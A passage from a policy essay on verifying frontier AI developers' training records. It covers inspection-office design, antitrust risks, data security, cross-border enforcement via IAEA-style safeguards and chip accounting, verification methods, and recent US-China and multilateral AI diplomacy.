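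The KPMG case shows why examiners shouldn't move straight to a company they have inspected. A bar of one or two years would be reasonable, but many good candidates would refuse the job if the bar left them without an income, so the office could pay part of their salary until it ends. New examiners who come from a developer should not handle that developer's records for at least as long, and nobody at the office should own shares in a covered developer.

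A developer also needs a way to challenge mistakes, since examiners and their software will make some. It could take a disputed finding to an independent panel, which would re-examine the evidence and decide within 30 days. If the panel needed longer, the office would publish its report on the planned date with the developer's objection attached. The panel should publish its decisions under the same redaction rules as the reports, to avoid the doubts that surround the PCAOB's secret appeals.

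The office would be easier to trust if someone repeated some of its work. Following the Gujarat design, a separate team could redo a random sample of finished checks without telling the examiners which ones. If the team found eight false entries in records where the examiners had found two, the public should know. The team could report to a legislature's audit office, which would also review whether the office inspected all developers equally often.

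### Competition law

Antitrust law limits what rivals may tell each other. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging sensitive business information can be evidence of such an agreement, or can itself break the law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar effect. If OpenAI learned from a shared ledger that Google would start a large training run in March, OpenAI could adjust its plans without either company contacting the other.

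US guidance for health care, which other industries also followed, generally tolerated data exchanges between companies if a third party managed them and the data was more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute, none could supply more than a quarter of any figure, and nobody could be able to identify a company's data. The government withdrew the guidance in 2023. Frontier developers would have struggled to meet it anyway, because there are so few of them that averaging would do little to hide each one's data.

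A legal duty to report to a public office is much safer than a voluntary exchange, because each developer sends its records to the office and the companies make no agreements with each other. The danger returns when the office sends information back to developers. It could tell every developer about a flaw in monitoring software, but it should not pass on release dates, chip purchases or the size of planned training runs. Developers' employees should not sit on any board that sees individual ledgers.

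The private standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning faces a greater antitrust risk. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a private standards association to keep plastic pipes out of its fire safety code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel pipe makers were not immune from antitrust law. A smaller AI developer could make a similar complaint if its largest rivals wrote a certification standard that it couldn't meet. An agreement among developers to slow development would be riskier still unless Congress exempted it.

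### One target for every secret

An office that kept copies of every developer's transcripts would be a very attractive target for spies. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the SEC's system for company filings, and read earnings reports before publication. The SEC later alleged that traders had made more than $4 million from those reports, and details of a frontier model's training would be worth far more.

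The best protection against theft is to hold very little. The office needs only the root hashes, the short records, its lists of sampled entries and its reports. The evidence can stay with the developers, so a thief who broke in would learn when training runs began but not how they worked. Where the office must hold a key to encrypted evidence, it could split the key with a second body so that neither could use it alone.

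Findings are also dangerous, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses at six laboratories could help someone attack them. The office should keep each developer's findings on a separate system and delete security details once the developer has fixed the fault and the time for appeals has passed. These measures make it harder to compare companies or reopen old cases, so the office would keep hashes of the deleted material and require the developer to preserve the originals.

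### What the developer's own auditors do

The developer's internal audit team, which corresponds to the second layer of the White House accord, would do much of the daily checking. This team is separate from the engineers who build the controls and the safety staff who run them. In most large companies it reports to a committee of the board, so that managers can't suppress its findings about their own work.

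Internal auditors check whether people followed the process, while the internal teams that the Frontier Model Forum describes assess what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. For a ledger, the auditors would confirm that recording software runs on every cluster, compare chip-hours with declared training runs each month, and draw their own samples of entries. They would also check that managers had corrected the faults found in the last inspection.

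Unlike outsiders, internal auditors know the systems, can read almost everything without endangering trade secrets, and can respond within hours. But they could come under the same pressure as Boeing's in-house checkers, so the office should use their work only after testing it. For instance, if the internal auditors had checked 500 entries, the office's examiners could repeat 50 of those checks at random. If all 50 results agreed, the office could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the auditors' checks were wrong, and could spend more time on incidents and missing records. If the results often disagreed, the office would have to examine the ledger without the auditors' help and report the disagreement to the board.

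## Applying the standard across national borders

An office that inspects only American developers can't check the whole industry, because China has developers near the frontier too. Brundage and colleagues think AI auditing needs incentives that reach every frontier company, including those abroad. A rule in one country would also give developers a reason to train in another, where they could rent computing power instead of building data centres.

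Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad to use American chips they can't buy. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department responded by requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so an American developer could still train a model in any of those countries. A ledger law should therefore apply to a company wherever it trains its models.

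Some developers, including several in China, publish their models' weights. Their ledgers could cover everything up to the release. After that, anyone in any country can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer has no record of what the model's agents do.

### Three ways to reach foreign developers

One country could make the ledger a condition of selling in its market. The PCAOB, for example, inspects foreign as well as American firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade China refused to let it in, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies risked losing their American listings, and in August 2022 China agreed to allow inspections. The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for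 nine weeks and found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined.

The threat worked because the Chinese companies wanted American investors' money. Such a threat would have less effect on a developer that sells little abroad or gives its models away, and none on a government laboratory. But if a developer sells even one product in the market, the law could require a ledger for the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The developer's home government might still forbid it to hand over the records.

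National offices could instead accept each other's inspections, an arrangement called mutual recognition. The United States and the European Union do this for factories that make medicines. They signed the first agreement in 1998, but American regulators did not finish assessing every EU member state's inspectorate until July 2019. AI offices could assess each other faster by having their inspectors check the same practice ledger with planted errors. Each office would inspect the developers in its own country and share only its conclusions, so fewer secrets would cross a border. But an office may go easy on a company its government wants to succeed.

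The third option is a treaty body that sends its own inspectors. It would depend less on any one government's honesty, but its inspectors could enter only the places the treaty covers.

| Arrangement | What it can reach | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| A condition of sale in one market | Companies that sell there, including their internal models if the law covers the whole company | Companies that sell nothing there; government laboratories |
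| Offices that accept each other's inspections | Developers in every member country, including their internal models | Non-members; military projects; faults that a national office ignores |
| Direct inspection by a treaty body | Sites that members declare, and others if the treaty allows | Non-members; military projects that the treaty exempts; well-hidden sites |

### How inspectors check nuclear material

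Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a new AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek report on an interview he gave to Politico. The IAEA checks that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons aren't diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. It works from accounts that the countries keep themselves:

1. Each country divides its nuclear plants into areas. The operator of each area records every delivery, shipment and loss.
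2. The operator measures everything in the area, usually once a year, and compares the result with the books.
3. The national authority collects these accounts and reports them to the IAEA.
4. Inspectors check the reports against the plant's own records, then count, weigh and measure a random sample of the material. They send small amounts to a laboratory. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

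Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. It should have 420 kg, but the operator finds 418 kg. The 2 kg gap may just be measurement error, and it is less than the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, however, a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. The 6% gap in the earlier chip-hour example poses the same problem.

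### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had accepted IAEA inspections, and through the 1980s the inspectors found no sign that it was diverting the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly, but they had gone only to the buildings that held declared material.

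The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement. A country that joins must also declare its uranium mines, its research on nuclear fuel and its production of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, normally with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two hours'. They also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which can reveal undeclared enrichment. About 140 countries now apply the protocol.

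Even with better detection, a country can refuse inspectors access. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Laboratory analysis suggested that it had done so several times. The IAEA asked to inspect two more sites, and North Korea refused. The agency could only refer the case to the UN Security Council, and North Korea later built nuclear weapons.

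The IAEA is also a weaker precedent for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most in AI. Both are among the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, so they choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. A treaty body for AI would need to inspect both countries more thoroughly than the IAEA ever has.

### Chips in place of uranium

The specialised chips that developers use to train models are the best counterpart to nuclear material. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by independent scientists, repeats some of the arguments for compute thresholds, such as that outsiders can measure computing power. It adds that governments can restrict access to chips, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. A register of the chips could therefore start at TSMC's factories.

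A country could then account for chips much as it does for plutonium, with data centres in place of nuclear plants. Suppose a country starts with 500,000 advanced chips, imports 200,000, exports 20,000 and scraps 10,000. It should have 670,000 left. If inspectors find only 655,000, 15,000 are missing, or about 2%. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in just over six months. Including cooling, they might use 20 to 30 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, so a government could plausibly hide them at an industrial site.

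Chips differ from nuclear material in several ways that make inspection harder:

- A chip can serve customers in the morning and train a secret model in the afternoon. Inspectors would therefore need accounts of chip-hours as well as chips.
- Enriching uranium leaves particles behind, but training a model leaves no physical trace on the building. An inspector who arrived after a developer had erased its files might find only ordinary machines.
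- The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability.
- Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. Accounts of chips can't show where the copies went.

An AI version of the Additional Protocol would therefore have to cover more than the ledgers. Countries could declare chip imports, new data centres and large power connections, and inspectors could visit undeclared sites at short notice. Inspectors would have to rely on satellite images, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work out where to look. Nobody has yet found an AI equivalent of the swabs that nuclear inspectors use to detect uranium.

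### Which methods work today

The UN board thinks outsiders can check, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has, where it is and how the developer divides it between training and serving customers. They could also check where training data came from and whether the developer followed its safety procedures. They can't yet reliably verify a model's inner workings.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and deposits its hash. The inspector later picks two consecutive copies at random, reruns the training between them on the declared data, and compares the result with the second copy. If the developer saved 1,000 copies, repeating ten intervals would take about 1% of the original computation. The results may not match exactly because machines differ slightly, so the inspector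 has to allow some error, which a forger could try to exploit.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested related checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). One uses the fact that a model fits data unusually well for a short time after training on it. If the developer lies about which data it used at a certain stage, the copy of the model saved at that stage won't show the expected effect. The checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every known attack on an earlier method. But the experiments used models far smaller than today's frontier systems. The checks also cover only one declared run, so they can't detect a second run the developer never mentioned.

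| Method | What it could show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records and interviewing staff | Who approved a run and how the developer used its chips | In use at a few companies, with their consent |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the declared data and method produced the model | Demonstrated on small models |
| Running a test in a protected part of a chip | The result of an agreed test, while the model and the questions stay secret | Possible on recent chips, but probably not secure against every government |
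| Sealed power meters and network monitors | How hard the chips worked and how much they communicated, but not what they computed | Proposed for AI data centres |
| Verification built into new chips | Potentially any property of a training run | Proposed; experts disagree on whether it can work between rival states |
| Data centres that rival states build and guard together | What a sensitive model does under agreed conditions | Proposed |

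Experts disagree widely about whether verification can be built into chips. According to the UN board, the most optimistic expect it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. Even if it worked, enough of the world's chips wouldn't have it for several more years. The board suggests starting with developers' own reports and tamper-evident logs, which is roughly what a ledger would provide.

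The board also describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a very large training run. The company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before giving the developer access. Countries could reserve this access for certified developers from participating countries, which would give other countries a reason to join. The system wouldn't cover developers that own their data centres, a limit it shares with cloud providers' bills.

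Later work has added options without settling which would work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues set out six largely independent approaches, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, so a cheating government would have to defeat several at once. But the researchers warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

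### The talks between the United States and China

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. No published text commits them to a common record format or to inspections.

The US-China dialogue on AI resulted from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. China confirmed afterwards that the two governments would hold formal talks, the South China Morning Post reported. They held the first round in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the announcement did not define an incident. She also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science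 adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. But no written statement from the meeting included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of AI talks would take place on 27 November, but neither side seems to have published results.

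The incident channel could still lead towards common records. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. That agreement would give them a shared definition for one type of ledger entry.

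### The joint statements

Other governments have gone further in calling for outside checks. On 21 September, Stubb and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement with 22 signatories, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation. It also urges governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and enable verification.

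Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* includes a figure from Finland's foreign ministry of nearly 30 supporting countries. The figure seems likely to refer to the same statement, in which case support has grown since the original signing. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories, and the statement isn't binding, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The statement doesn't mention shared records or a common ledger.

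Britain and France did sign a second text on 9 November, along with seven other countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. That text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), comes closer to a common format. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised form and to create a public repository. They also saw value in classifying incidents the same way. But a summary of test results is much less than a ledger, and the declaration gives nobody the right to inspect the underlying records. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are not among the signatories.

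Canada's ambassador to the UN, David Lametti, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries could combine their economic weight with California's to influence the largest AI companies. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks an international framework will be very hard to create before the United States has a domestic one. The coalition Lametti describes could require developers to keep the ledger in order to sell in its markets, but its inspectors would still need American or Chinese permission to enter most of the data centres where developers train frontier models.
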